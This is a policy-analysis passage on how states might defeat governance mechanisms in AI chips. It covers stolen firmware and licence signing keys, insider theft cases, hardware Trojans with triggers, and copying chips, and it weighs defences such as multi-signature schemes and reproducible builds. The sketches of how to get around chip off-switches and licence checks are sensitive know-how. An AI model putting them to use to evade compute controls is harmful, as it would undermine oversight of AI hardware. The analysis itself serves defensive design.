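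The smart-card experts also considered how quickly a stolen key loses its value. An attack that takes a week is useless if the card holds only its own key and the bank cancels that key within days of the card's loss, but a thief might profit from a year-long attack on a card that holds a key used throughout the system. A regulator could likewise give each governed chip its own key and quickly cancel the keys of missing chips. If the regulator knew which chips were missing, it could then reject their forged location reports, but cancelling a key would not disable a chip whose off-switch the laboratory had already cut out.

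### What American laboratories went after

The clearest public view of how a state chooses its targets comes from secret American documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor. The Intercept described in 2015 how the documents covered an annual CIA-sponsored conference where researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, presented work on breaking the security of Apple's devices.

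Apple built two kinds of key into its processors. One was different in every device, and Apple kept no copy. The other, the Group ID, was the same in every device with the same type of processor, so every iPhone 4 shared one with the original iPad. The Group ID protected the firmware that starts the device.

The researchers tried to recover the shared key. At the 2011 conference, one talk was about measuring signals that leaked from the unopened chip, and another was about extracting the key physically. They wrote that the key would let them decrypt the firmware and search it for flaws they could exploit across the whole product line. By 2012 they had moved on to Apple's next processor.

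Nobody outside the programme knows whether it worked. The documents do not record a result, and CIO's *Snowden docs show CIA's attempts to defeat Apple device security* also found it unclear whether the researchers ever recovered the key. Zdziarski, an iPhone security researcher, thought The Intercept had overstated the story's importance. He described the physical extraction as speculative research, not a finished tool, and said the key could not be used to read anyone's personal data. His second objection matters less for governed chips, because a state that wants to remove a usage limit has no interest in personal data, and many of the proposed limits would be in start-up firmware.

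So the Apple work is good evidence of what a state laboratory looks for, even though it is poor evidence that one can defeat a chip. The researchers were willing to spend heavily on a few processors because one result could be useful against millions of devices. In the cost formula's terms, they were paying *F* to get *c* close to zero, so Ansari's point about scaling would not have worried them.

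At the same conference in 2010, other researchers said they could extract the keys that Microsoft's disk encryption stored in TPMs. Tarnovsky announced that year an attack on a TPM that he had carried out in his own laboratory. The reporting does not give the state's method, cost or time per chip, so it is impossible to say whether the state was ahead of him, or by how much.

The researchers also admitted that American intelligence agencies depended on "a very small number of security flaws, many of which are public", and that Apple eventually fixed them. One talk reviewed the methods that hobbyists used to unlock iPhones. A state with very large resources was still reading what hobbyists published, which fits the argument that a state can do at least what hobbyists can. Its reliance on public flaws also suggests that even a state had difficulty finding new ones.

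The budget gives some idea of *F*. A related programme, the Analysis of Target Systems Project, had $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012, which puts it between RAND's fourth and fifth levels. It planned to have new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. Dividing the $35 million by 50 gives about $700,000 per product. This is only a rough guide because the budget and the target are for different years, many of the products may have needed no laboratory work, and nobody has said whether the project met its target. But even ten times as much, $7 million, would be trivial for a state that wanted 100,000 AI chips.

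Designers can take away part of what the Apple researchers wanted by giving each chip its own keys, or by keeping secrets off the chip altogether, as in Petrie's main design. But they cannot make every chip's firmware and circuits different, so a mistake in either will be present in all of them. Encrypting the firmware with a shared key, as Apple did, forces a laboratory to get past the encryption before it can look for mistakes in the firmware.

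The Flashbots essay argues that open designs would improve faster, and criticises the hardware industry, which has long kept its designs secret and taken legal action against researchers who exposed flaws. For a governed chip, openness would mean giving a hostile state firmware that it might otherwise spend millions of dollars extracting, but everyone else could then look for flaws too, ideally before the chips went on sale. If a state can extract the firmware anyway, secrecy mostly keeps out the people who would have reported the flaws. Openness therefore looks like the better choice against a state, though secrecy is more useful against a smuggler with no laboratory.

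A state that wanted to unlock 100,000 chips would probably look for a flaw they all share before buying ion-beam equipment. The $933 million in the worked case would fund the Analysis of Target Systems Project at its 2012 budget for more than 26 years.

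## What insiders, stolen keys and compromised suppliers can give a state

A state that wanted to unlock 100,000 governed chips could skip the laboratory if it obtained the vendor's firmware signing key. If it spent $10 million on getting the key, the budget at RAND's fourth level, that would come to $100 per chip, compared with about $9,300 per chip in the worked case for an ion-beam laboratory. The state could spend more than $900 million on the key before the laboratory became cheaper.

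Nobody has published what such a key would really cost. The price would depend mostly on how many people have access to the key, and its value to the state would depend on whether the vendor could replace it after the theft.

### Where the secrets are

The first secrets are the design files, which include the circuit layouts and the firmware's source code. Many engineers at the vendor and its suppliers need parts of these files to do their jobs. The vendor signs each firmware release with a key that very few people should be able to use.

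Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the vendor fuses a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. This key certifies a second key, which signs the chip's attestations. A verifier follows a chain of certificates from an attestation's signature back to the vendor's certificate authority, the system that certifies every genuine chip. Without the chain, the verifier would know only that some key had signed the attestation.

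Chips that need an operating licence also depend on the key the issuer uses to sign licences. The table shows what a state could do with each of these secrets.

| Secret | Usual holder | What a state could do with it | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files and firmware source code | Many engineers | Search for flaws, or plan a copy without the mechanism | None directly, but all of them if it finds a shared flaw |
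| Firmware signing key | A few people at the vendor | Load firmware that ignores the rules | Every chip that trusts the key |
| Licence signing key | The vendor or a regulator | Issue its own licences | Every chip that trusts the key |
| One chip's secret key | The chip | Forge that chip's reports | One |
| Factory records of chip keys, if the factory keeps any | The manufacturer or vendor | Forge reports from any chip in the records | Every chip in the records |
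| Certificate authority's key | The vendor | Make up chips that look genuine to a verifier | Any number of invented chips |

Each of these thefts would be a class break, except those of the design files and the single chip's key. But their usefulness would depend on the state. The certificate authority's key and the factory records only help a state lie about its chips, so they matter most to a covertly adversarial state. An openly adversarial state just wants the chips to run, so it would go after the firmware or licence key.

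The firmware key may be the most valuable because other mechanisms depend on firmware. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters that record how many operations it performs, and Ansari describes a proposal to use them to limit chips. This would be the cheapest way to meter a chip, but he considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A state that could sign its own firmware could probably falsify the counts.

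An insider can also misuse a key without copying it. Vendors can keep signing keys in hardware that makes signatures but never releases the key, so an employee could get one false firmware release signed without being able to take the key. An intruder in a licence server could approve licences only until the operator removed him, and the last of those licences would eventually expire. A state with a copy of the relevant key could keep signing firmware or licences after losing its access to the vendor or server.

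### Engineers who copied chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages of the company's confidential files between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

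His methods were simple. He uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account, then downloaded them from there to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. By then he had founded an AI company in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said that he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

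Whether Ding was working for the Chinese state is still in dispute. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others. The judge found too little evidence that, when Ding took the files, he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding did apply for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the uploads.

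On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because the judge thought that range did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. The Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

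In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four others, including a start-up programme that had given it seed money. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets (both reported in Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

Ding's motive matters for the law but much less for the security of a chip, because a state can buy or steal files from someone who took them for his own business. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for about eleven months at Google, so a vendor should not expect its design files to stay secret from a competent intelligence service.

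The second case involved one of TSMC's suppliers. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. From the second half of 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for technical information about TSMC's newest process, 2-nanometre. Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026) reports that the material, which included secrets about the machines that etch the circuits, was photographed so that Tokyo Electron could improve its own equipment.

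Prosecutors said Chen's motive was to help his new employer win more orders from TSMC. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, at least 18 months after he started asking.

In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. On 30 July Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two engineers' appeals, which made all four sentences final. An employee of the Tokyo Electron subsidiary was still appealing her conviction for destroying evidence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

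The subsidiary received a suspended penalty and has to pay NT$150 million (about $4.6 million), two thirds of it to TSMC. In a statement reported in 高's *台積電2奈米機密保護案裁決出爐*, Tokyo Electron said the investigation and ruling had found no organised involvement by the company and no leak to third parties. But the subsidiary admitted the offence, and neither the company nor prosecutors appealed its penalty, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*. The admission is compatible with Tokyo Electron's statement, because prosecutors had accused the company of failing to supervise Chen.

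Neither case is known to have involved a signing key. Far more people need to read a design than to sign firmware, so a vendor can guard the key much more closely. The cases are therefore good evidence that insiders can take design secrets, but much weaker evidence that they can take signing keys.

These cases probably understate what a state could do. Ding and Chen were engineers looking for business, without an intelligence service to train them or hide what they were doing. We also know about them only because they were caught. A long prison sentence may deter an engineer who plans to stay in Taiwan, but a state can offer a recruit somewhere else to live.

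Criminals can sometimes steal signing material from a chip company too. When the Lapsus$ group broke into Nvidia in 2022, it published two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and other criminals used them to disguise malware. This was not a class break of Nvidia's processors, because the certificates had already expired and applied to software on the computer rather than firmware in the chip.

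A state's main advantage over such a gang is persistence. Lapsus$ made its theft public, so Nvidia knew what it had lost. A state that copied a key would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and if the vendor happened to change the key, the state could go back for the new one.

A state may also be able to give orders to the vendor. For an international treaty, Gloria Z considers secret backdoors and vendor collusion realistic enough to plan for, and thinks it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on vendors based in one country. Background checks on employees would not prevent this, because the employees might be following their own government's instructions.

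### Requiring several signatures

One defence is to make sure that no single key is enough. For example, five organisations could each hold a signing key, and the chip could require valid signatures from any three before it accepted new firmware. If a state has a chance *p* of compromising each holder, and the five are independent, its chance of getting at least three keys is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{5-i}$$

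This helps a lot against a weak attacker and not at all against a strong enough one.

| Chance of compromising each holder | One signature required | Any three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |

Requiring all five signatures protects much better against theft, but then a single holder who loses a key or refuses to sign can block every update.

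The holders may not be independent either. If all five protect their keys with the same product, a state that finds a flaw in it may get all five keys with little more effort than it needs to get one. The holders should therefore use different equipment and be in different countries, which makes the system harder to run.

If a quorum of states controlled the rules in flexHEG, the guarded-box design, no single government could relax them for itself. Ansari gives multiparty control the lowest of his four feasibility ratings, "speculative", and writes that nobody has worked out a detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips.

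A veto would be especially awkward in flexHEG because chips must be updated about every three months. If each update needed every state's signature, one state could stop everyone's chips within months by refusing to sign. It would also stop its own, but a state with plenty of ungoverned chips might not mind. The designers intend the interval to be adjustable, so the other states could lengthen it if doing so did not also require unanimous approval. A majority rule avoids the problem, but a state may then have to accept changes it voted against.

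Extra signatures also don't help if the signers approve firmware that an attacker has altered. A build system turns the engineers' source code into the firmware that the chip runs. An attacker who controls that system can add code that was never in the source, and five honest organisations may then sign the result.

The remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same firmware. Each signer can then build the firmware separately and refuse to sign if the results differ. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet normal practice and could be especially difficult for AI software, which is complicated and often secret. Reproducibility should be easier to achieve for a small piece of security firmware than for everything that runs on an AI chip. A reproducible build would not reveal a flaw hidden in the source code itself.

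A vendor may certify thousands of chips a day, so officials from five organisations cannot approve each factory certificate by hand. They could instead approve a daily list of new chips and compare its length with the number of chips that left the production line. This would make it difficult for an insider to add thousands of invented chips, but he might still add a few by reporting some real ones as defective.

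### Replacing a stolen key

A stolen firmware key is harder to revoke than a stolen bank key, because the chips that accept it are in the thief's building, whereas a bank can stop accepting a key on its own computers.

Ansari notes that the security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design keep their public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently. Neither an attacker nor the vendor can replace the public key. Anyone who steals the matching private key can therefore issue licences for every chip built with that public key for as long as the chips last.

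Requiring regular updates does not solve this, because a state with the firmware signing key can sign its own updates, and its chips will accept them as current. The vendor could send out an update that rejects the stolen key, but the state would not install it.

A better design uses two levels of keys. The vendor keeps a root key offline and uses it only to approve a working key for, say, three months at a time. The working key signs firmware or licences daily, so more people and machines have to handle it. If a state steals the working key, the chips stop accepting that key's signatures when the three months end.

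The state could instead try to stop the clock, so the chip needs a way of measuring time that its owner cannot interfere with. Someone could still steal the root key, but the vendor would need to take it out of storage only four times a year, with several organisations present, which gives an insider fewer opportunities.

Stolen attestation keys are easier to deal with because the verifier is out of the state's reach and can stop accepting a copied key. If the certificate authority's key is stolen, the regulator can no longer use certificates to tell real chips from invented ones, but it can still check whether a chip is in a registry made at the factory. To get past both checks, the state would have to alter the registry or copy a registered chip's key.

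All of this depends on someone discovering the theft, which is difficult when the original key is still where it should be. Public logs could help. Gloria Z describes companies that publish each software release in a log that anyone can inspect, so they cannot secretly give one user a different version. A regulator could similarly compare the firmware fingerprint in each attestation with a public log of firmware releases. Firmware that was properly signed but missing from the log would suggest that someone had misused the signing key. A state could hide this by forging the attestation too, but it would need a second key.

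Another defence is to avoid keeping secrets at the factory. If a chip derives its key from a physically unclonable function, the vendor never needs a copy. Gloria Z considers trust in the manufacturer unavoidable unless chips use something like this. It would protect against a thief who wanted the factory's records of chip keys. But someone still has to certify that each key belongs to a genuine chip, and a dishonest employee could certify a key that belonged to an ordinary computer.

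### Changes made before the chip is sold

A hardware Trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits that makes the chip misbehave in a way that helps an attacker. Someone can insert one by editing the design files, altering the patterns from which the factory prints the circuits, or adding a component when the chip is packaged. The factory will copy any change in the design or the printing patterns into every chip it makes from them.

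A Trojan could be very small. A signature check ends in a yes or a no, and a few extra transistors might be enough to make the result always yes. Even if the Trojan needed 1,000 transistors, that would be only one in every 80 million on an H100.

A chip that accepted every signature would fail a simple test, so a careful saboteur would make the flaw depend on a trigger. Petrie's licences rely on each security block generating a fresh random number. Suppose a Trojan makes every block produce the same number after a certain input. While still an ordinary customer, the state could request one licence for that number, then activate the Trojan and reuse the licence indefinitely. The chip would pass any test that did not include the trigger, and the issuer would see nothing odd in a single request. Petrie's plan to mix several block designs on each chip would help, because the saboteur would have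 to alter every design.

Ansari ranks this kind of attack above laboratory work because of its scale, since *c* is close to zero in the cost formula. This is a good argument about how much damage a Trojan would do, but it is little help in judging how likely one is. The state has to insert the Trojan before production starts, perhaps years before it gets the chips, whereas a laboratory can work on chips the state already has. The state also needs access to the design or the factory. The TSMC case shows that a supplier's employee could get photographs of secret information, but altering a production run unnoticed would be much harder.

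The available defences cover different stages. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be completely open source, so that every government can look for hidden changes before production. Open designs for security chips already exist, and Gloria Z mentions that companies have put some of them in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Opening the design also leaves less for someone like Ding to steal. But a design with no hidden changes does not prove that the factory followed it.

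Inspectors can check for a hardware Trojan by taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing the circuits with the design. If every chip contains the Trojan, they need to open only one, provided they can recognise the change among billions of transistors. If a saboteur altered only some of the chips, they would have to open more. If he altered the design files before anyone reviewed them, the chips would match the design and the comparison would reveal nothing. Inspectors will also miss a Trojan in the packaging unless they take their samples after the chips are packaged.

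An auditor could watch the factory instead. As Gloria Z points out, everyone else would then have to trust the auditor, who could also be bribed or threatened. Several auditors from rival countries would be harder to corrupt than one, much as several signers would be.

How much this matters depends on whether the chips enforce export controls or a treaty. Under export controls, the likely attacker is a buyer that doesn't control the vendor or the factory, so it would need an insider or a compromised supplier to plant a Trojan. Under a treaty, the rules would also bind the countries that design and make the chips, which have the best opportunity to plant one. China, for example, would have good reason to suspect a chip designed in California, however well it withstood attacks by Chinese laboratories.

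The manufacturers may not agree to the shared supply-chain monitoring that Petrie and colleagues propose. Taiwan has just sent an engineer to prison for ten years over secrets from TSMC's production lines, and inspectors from a rival state might see some of the same secrets. Making the guarantee processor in a separate, older factory with fewer secrets would be easier, and should be possible because the processor is a much simpler chip. But Petrie's security blocks have to be on the AI chip itself, so inspectors would need access to the factories that make the most advanced chips.

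## Whether a state can copy or build the chips it needs

A state that wants to make its own chips can start by copying someone else's. For about two decades, the Soviet Union and its allies tried to supply themselves with computers by copying American ones. Declassified CIA assessments describe how well this worked.

### Copies of IBM, DEC and Intel designs

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to adapt IBM's System/360, a successful family of large computers, to the parts that Soviet industry could make. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), one model appeared in 1971 and most of the others in 1973, and the copying took longer than IBM had needed to develop the originals. The Soviets later copied minicomputers from two other American companies, DEC and Hewlett-Packard, and also copied microprocessors.

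Software was much of the reason for the Soviets to copy American computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) notes that adopting IBM's proven design spared them much of the research and most of the programming. Two Soviet minicomputers could run DEC's programs unchanged. Two others followed Hewlett-Packard's design but could not run its software, so the Soviets lost much of the benefit of copying it.

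The copies were rarely exact. An institute in Kiev began work on its version of Intel's 8080 microprocessor in August 1976, two years after Intel introduced the chip, and completed prototypes in 1977 and 1978 (Yakovlev, 2021, *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor*). Some blocks of the Soviet chip resembled Intel's, but the layout differed significantly. Yakovlev compares the work to translating literature, because the result had to do the same job as the original and also suit the domestic factory.

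The table shows how far behind the copies were. Yakovlev is the source for the 8080 and the last row, and the CIA's 1985 assessment is the source for the others.

| American original | Soviet-bloc counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 8080 | K580 | 3 to 4 years, to the first prototypes |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | About 6 years |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | About 6 years |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | About 7 years |
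| DEC PDP-11 minicomputers | SM-4 and SM-5 | 3 to 5 years |
| IBM System/360 and System/370 | Ryad-1 and Ryad-2 | 7 to 8 years |
| Intel 80286 and 80386 | None | Never produced |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because they compare when each side first delivered a product, regardless of how many it could make or how good they were. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity and quality would add about four years to the lag in large computers. It also found that Soviet microprocessors seldom approached the performance of their American counterparts.

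The microprocessor lags in the table do not rise steadily, and for a while the Soviets were catching up. In about a decade they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, much of it illegally. American officials thought this had helped cut the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10 or 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six by the mid-1980s. But in 1985 the CIA expected the lag in microprocessors to grow again as Western 32-bit chips matured. Yakovlev's account suggests that the CIA was right. The Kiev institute produced equivalents of the 8080 and the 8086, but the Soviet Union could not do the same for the 80286 or the 80386.

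### Why denser chips were harder to copy

The 8080 had a few thousand transistors and the 80386 had about 275,000. Anyone copying the later chip had more to trace, but manufacturing it was the greater difficulty. Smaller features need better equipment and cleaner materials, and a speck of dust that would have fallen harmlessly between two wires on an older chip can ruin a newer one.

Copying even an early chip required many new skills. CPU Shack (2025) describes a Soviet team that copied a Texas Instruments circuit by removing the cover and recording the pattern of its components. Manufacturing the circuit was harder than tracing it, because the team of 250 people had to master more than 300 operations from scratch.

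A factory with limited manufacturing ability could divide a processor among several simpler chips. Western companies did this too, but the Soviets did it even with types of circuit that Western and Japanese companies considered inefficient to divide. The CIA attributed this to poor Soviet manufacturing, because making a processor on a single chip has stricter requirements for the equipment and the process.

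Low output also made Soviet chipmaking harder to improve. Western companies and their allies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers said that their large volumes quickly exposed the steps that caused most rejects, so a factory that made few chips learned slowly. Chris Miller, a historian of the industry, says in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that the United States had a huge civilian market to pay for research, as well as suppliers in Europe and Asia, and that the Soviet Union had neither.

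Even with a complete foreign-built factory, the Soviet Union could fall far short of the factory's capacity. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, a durable type of computer memory useful in missiles. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese machines.

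People and documents often helped more than samples did. Another CIA assessment found that the developers of the IBM copies benefited more from IBM's technical information, some of it proprietary, than from studying its hardware. According to Asia Times, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who fled as the arrests of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg approached, persuaded Khrushchev to build a centre for electronics at Zelenograd, and Barr led the effort to make integrated circuits. Copying from samples was also risky because, according to Freethink, the CIA made sure that many of the American chips the Soviets obtained were faulty.

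If that is still true, a state that wants to build chips gains more from an engineer who copies a chip company's files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, than from a crate of smuggled processors.

### From a stolen design to a working chip

Someone copying a chip today might start with its layout, the set of patterns that a factory prints onto silicon one layer at a time. But a layout only works with the manufacturing process it was drawn for. The process determines how narrow wires can be, how close together they can run, how many layers of wiring there are and how fast the transistors switch. So SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could not simply print a layout drawn for TSMC.

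So the copier has to redesign the chip. If they have stolen the source files that describe what the circuits do, software can convert much of the logic to the new process. If they have only the layout or a finished chip, they must first work out the logic from billions of transistors. Either way, specialists will probably have to redraw the circuits that exchange data with memory and other chips, because these depend closely on how the transistors behave. Even moving the Soviet copy of the Intel 8080 from one domestic process to a slightly finer one meant redesigning the edges of the chip.

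The copier would leave out the governance mechanism while redrawing the chip. In the CNAS design, he would remove one security module. In Petrie's, he would have to find up to 10,000 security blocks, which together take up about half a percent of the transistors, and test that nothing else depended on them. That could take months if the designers had hidden the blocks well, but he would be redrawing the rest of the chip anyway.

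Once a state has a chip design, it still has to manufacture the chip. Factories print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines do. Without EUV, a factory can still make small features by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns, but each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of misaligning the patterns.

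The extra cost of making chips without EUV may be small. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that making a 5-nanometre chip this way would raise the cost of lithography by 55% to 60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by only about 20%, which a subsidised factory could easily absorb.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is a bigger problem. If defects fall at random with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area *A* has none is

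$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's 7-nanometre process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's comparable processes. This difference hardly matters for a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, since 87% of SMIC's chips would be free of defects, compared with 93% of TSMC's. But a large AI chip is about 8 square centimetres, and at that size 33% of SMIC's chips would be free of defects, compared with 57% of TSMC's.

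Designers can recover some of the loss by switching off a faulty part of a chip and selling the rest. They can also make the processor from two smaller dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer). With dies of 4 square centimetres, SMIC would get a yield of 57%, as good as TSMC's with one large die. The Soviets divided their processors for a similar reason.

The copier also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Without enough of it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. A packaging plant then has to join the processor and the memory with thousands of tiny connections, and a mistake at this stage can waste all of them. If a state has *G* good processors and *M* stacks of memory a year, needs *m* stacks for each chip, and can package *K* chips, it will end up with

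$$N = \min\left(G,\; \frac{M}{m},\; K\right)$$

If a state makes a million good processors that each need six memory stacks but can get only 3 million stacks, it can build only 500,000 AI chips. Doubling its processor yield would not raise that number.

A faithful copy of an Nvidia chip would run the software written for the original, but a company can also design its own chip to be compatible with that software. Patel and colleagues reported that the Chinese firm MetaX was doing this. They also thought that China could already design leading chips, so copying would save China effort on design, which it already does well.

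### What China can make

Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, but that is expected to fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, the company expected its revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion.

If all the revenue came from those 750,000 chips, each would sell for about $16,000. Three of them would cost less than one of the H200s that a Chinese university bought for $61,500, and they would not need unlocking. The price of home-made chips is therefore unlikely to make China prefer governed ones. But China makes too few chips, and for some purposes they are not good enough.

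SMIC makes the 950PR with a process called N+3, without EUV machines. Sources disagree on how advanced N+3 is. Patel and colleagues expected it to be a 5-nanometre process, while Tom's Hardware describes it as 7-nanometre-class. These names are marketing labels and do not measure any part of a transistor. Patel and colleagues also gave a better test, a density of more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre.

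Estimates of SMIC's yields also conflict. In 2023, some commentators put the yield of the previous process at 10%, a figure Patel and colleagues dismissed as nonsense. Tom's Hardware gives no percentage but says SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalent processes, and that the 950PR's size makes this worse.

Huawei's target for the 950PR is low enough to suggest that production is going badly, or at least slowly. SMIC plans to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 a year, even if half were faulty. At that rate, 20,000 wafers a month would supply nearly 7 million dies a year, about nine times the number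 of 950PRs Huawei wants to make. Phone chips use some of the wafers and an AI chip may need more than one die, but these may not explain the whole difference. Yields may be much lower than Patel and colleagues believed, or something other than wafers may be limiting Huawei's output.

Memory is the most likely obstacle. No Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The United States bars the three leading producers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling it to China. In 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that nothing restricted China's access to HBM.

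CXMT, the world's fourth-largest producer of ordinary memory, is China's best hope of making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It had planned to launch a type called HBM3 in the first half of 2026. That spring, Telepolis.pl's *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* (2026) reported that China could manage only short trial runs, and that many analysts doubted full production would start that year. By November, CXMT was reportedly making early batches of the faster HBM3E on a process it had not fully qualified, but its prospectus lists no HBM project. The leading producers were already moving on to HBM4, the next generation.

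Lack of money is not holding CXMT back. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and runs three factories, each able to make about 100,000 wafers a month. But like SMIC, it has no EUV machines. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much more Huawei can get.

Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, design AI chips. Biren and Moore Threads do not disclose which factories they use. If they depend on SMIC, they compete with Huawei for the same wafers, so more designers would not mean more chips.

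Analysts have compared Huawei's best chips to Nvidia's H200, which is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest. According to Telepolis.pl, Chinese chips are improving with each generation but remain well behind Nvidia's.

The gap is probably smaller for running AI models than for training them. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, gave up training a model called R2 on Huawei's chips because the chips were unstable, the connections between them were too slow, and Huawei's software was immature. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model. DeepSeek has not confirmed this account, and it may have given up only because it had too little time to adapt its programs.

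In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, optimised for Huawei's chips with the help of Huawei's engineers. V4 uses only a small part of the model to answer each query, and this kind of work suits Huawei's 950PR chip better than training does. Huawei scheduled a related chip meant for training, the 950DT, for the last quarter of 2026. How well DeepSeek or another company can train on the 950DT will be better evidence of China's independence in chips than the success of V4.

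It is also unclear how far Huawei has replaced Nvidia in China. Nvidia's chief executive says its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, and The Standard cites a company statement from August that its sales to Chinese data centres were close to nothing. IDC, however, gave Nvidia the largest share for the first half of the year. The figures may cover different sales or periods, but IDC's make China look much more dependent on American chips than Nvidia's do.

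### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei got the vast majority of the silicon for its Ascend 910B and 910C by deceiving TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware, so it did not rely on SMIC for most of the AI chips it had by 2025.

CSIS reported an allegation about front companies involving more than 2 million dies. Lennart Heim, who analyzes computing power, estimates the number at about 3 million in 2024, enough for 1.4 million to 1.5 million 910C chips, which use two dies each. For comparison, Nvidia produced about a million H20s in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Chinese customers bought almost all of them.

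Heim estimates that the deception gave Huawei enough silicon for about twice as many AI chips as the number of 950PRs it hopes to make in 2026. This compares only the number of chips, not their performance, and the 950PR is a newer design. Still, it suggests that fooling a foreign factory was much easier than matching one.

Because of the dies, anyone who counted Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 as the output of Chinese factories would have considerably overestimated what those factories could produce. The 950PR is a better test of Chinese production because SMIC makes it. Preventing another such deception would not deprive Huawei of the chips it has already built.

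### States with laboratories but no factories

Few states are in China's position. The table compares the means several states have to attack governed chips or avoid using them. The last column is based on the public record, but the other entries are rough judgements because states do not publish what their laboratories and spies can do.

| State | Laboratory able to attack a finished chip | Intelligence services able to recruit insiders or break into firms | Leading-edge fabrication |
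|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes; Sandia worked on Apple's processors | Yes, among the strongest | Yes, at Intel, with Dutch lithography machines |
| China | Yes | Yes, among the strongest | Partly: 7-nanometre-class, without EUV |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes, at TSMC |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes, at Samsung, which also makes HBM |
| Russia | Probably | Yes, among the strongest | No |
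| North Korea | Doubtful | Yes, mainly through hacking | No |
| Gulf states | Could probably buy one | Could hire much of the skill | No |

Most states that could attack a governed chip cannot build a substitute. Russia is the clearest example. It inherited Soviet experience in taking chips apart, and its intelligence services could try to steal a vendor's signing key. But Yakovlev writes that Russia still makes variants of fairly old Western processors, and that the Soviet Union fell permanently behind in modern ones.

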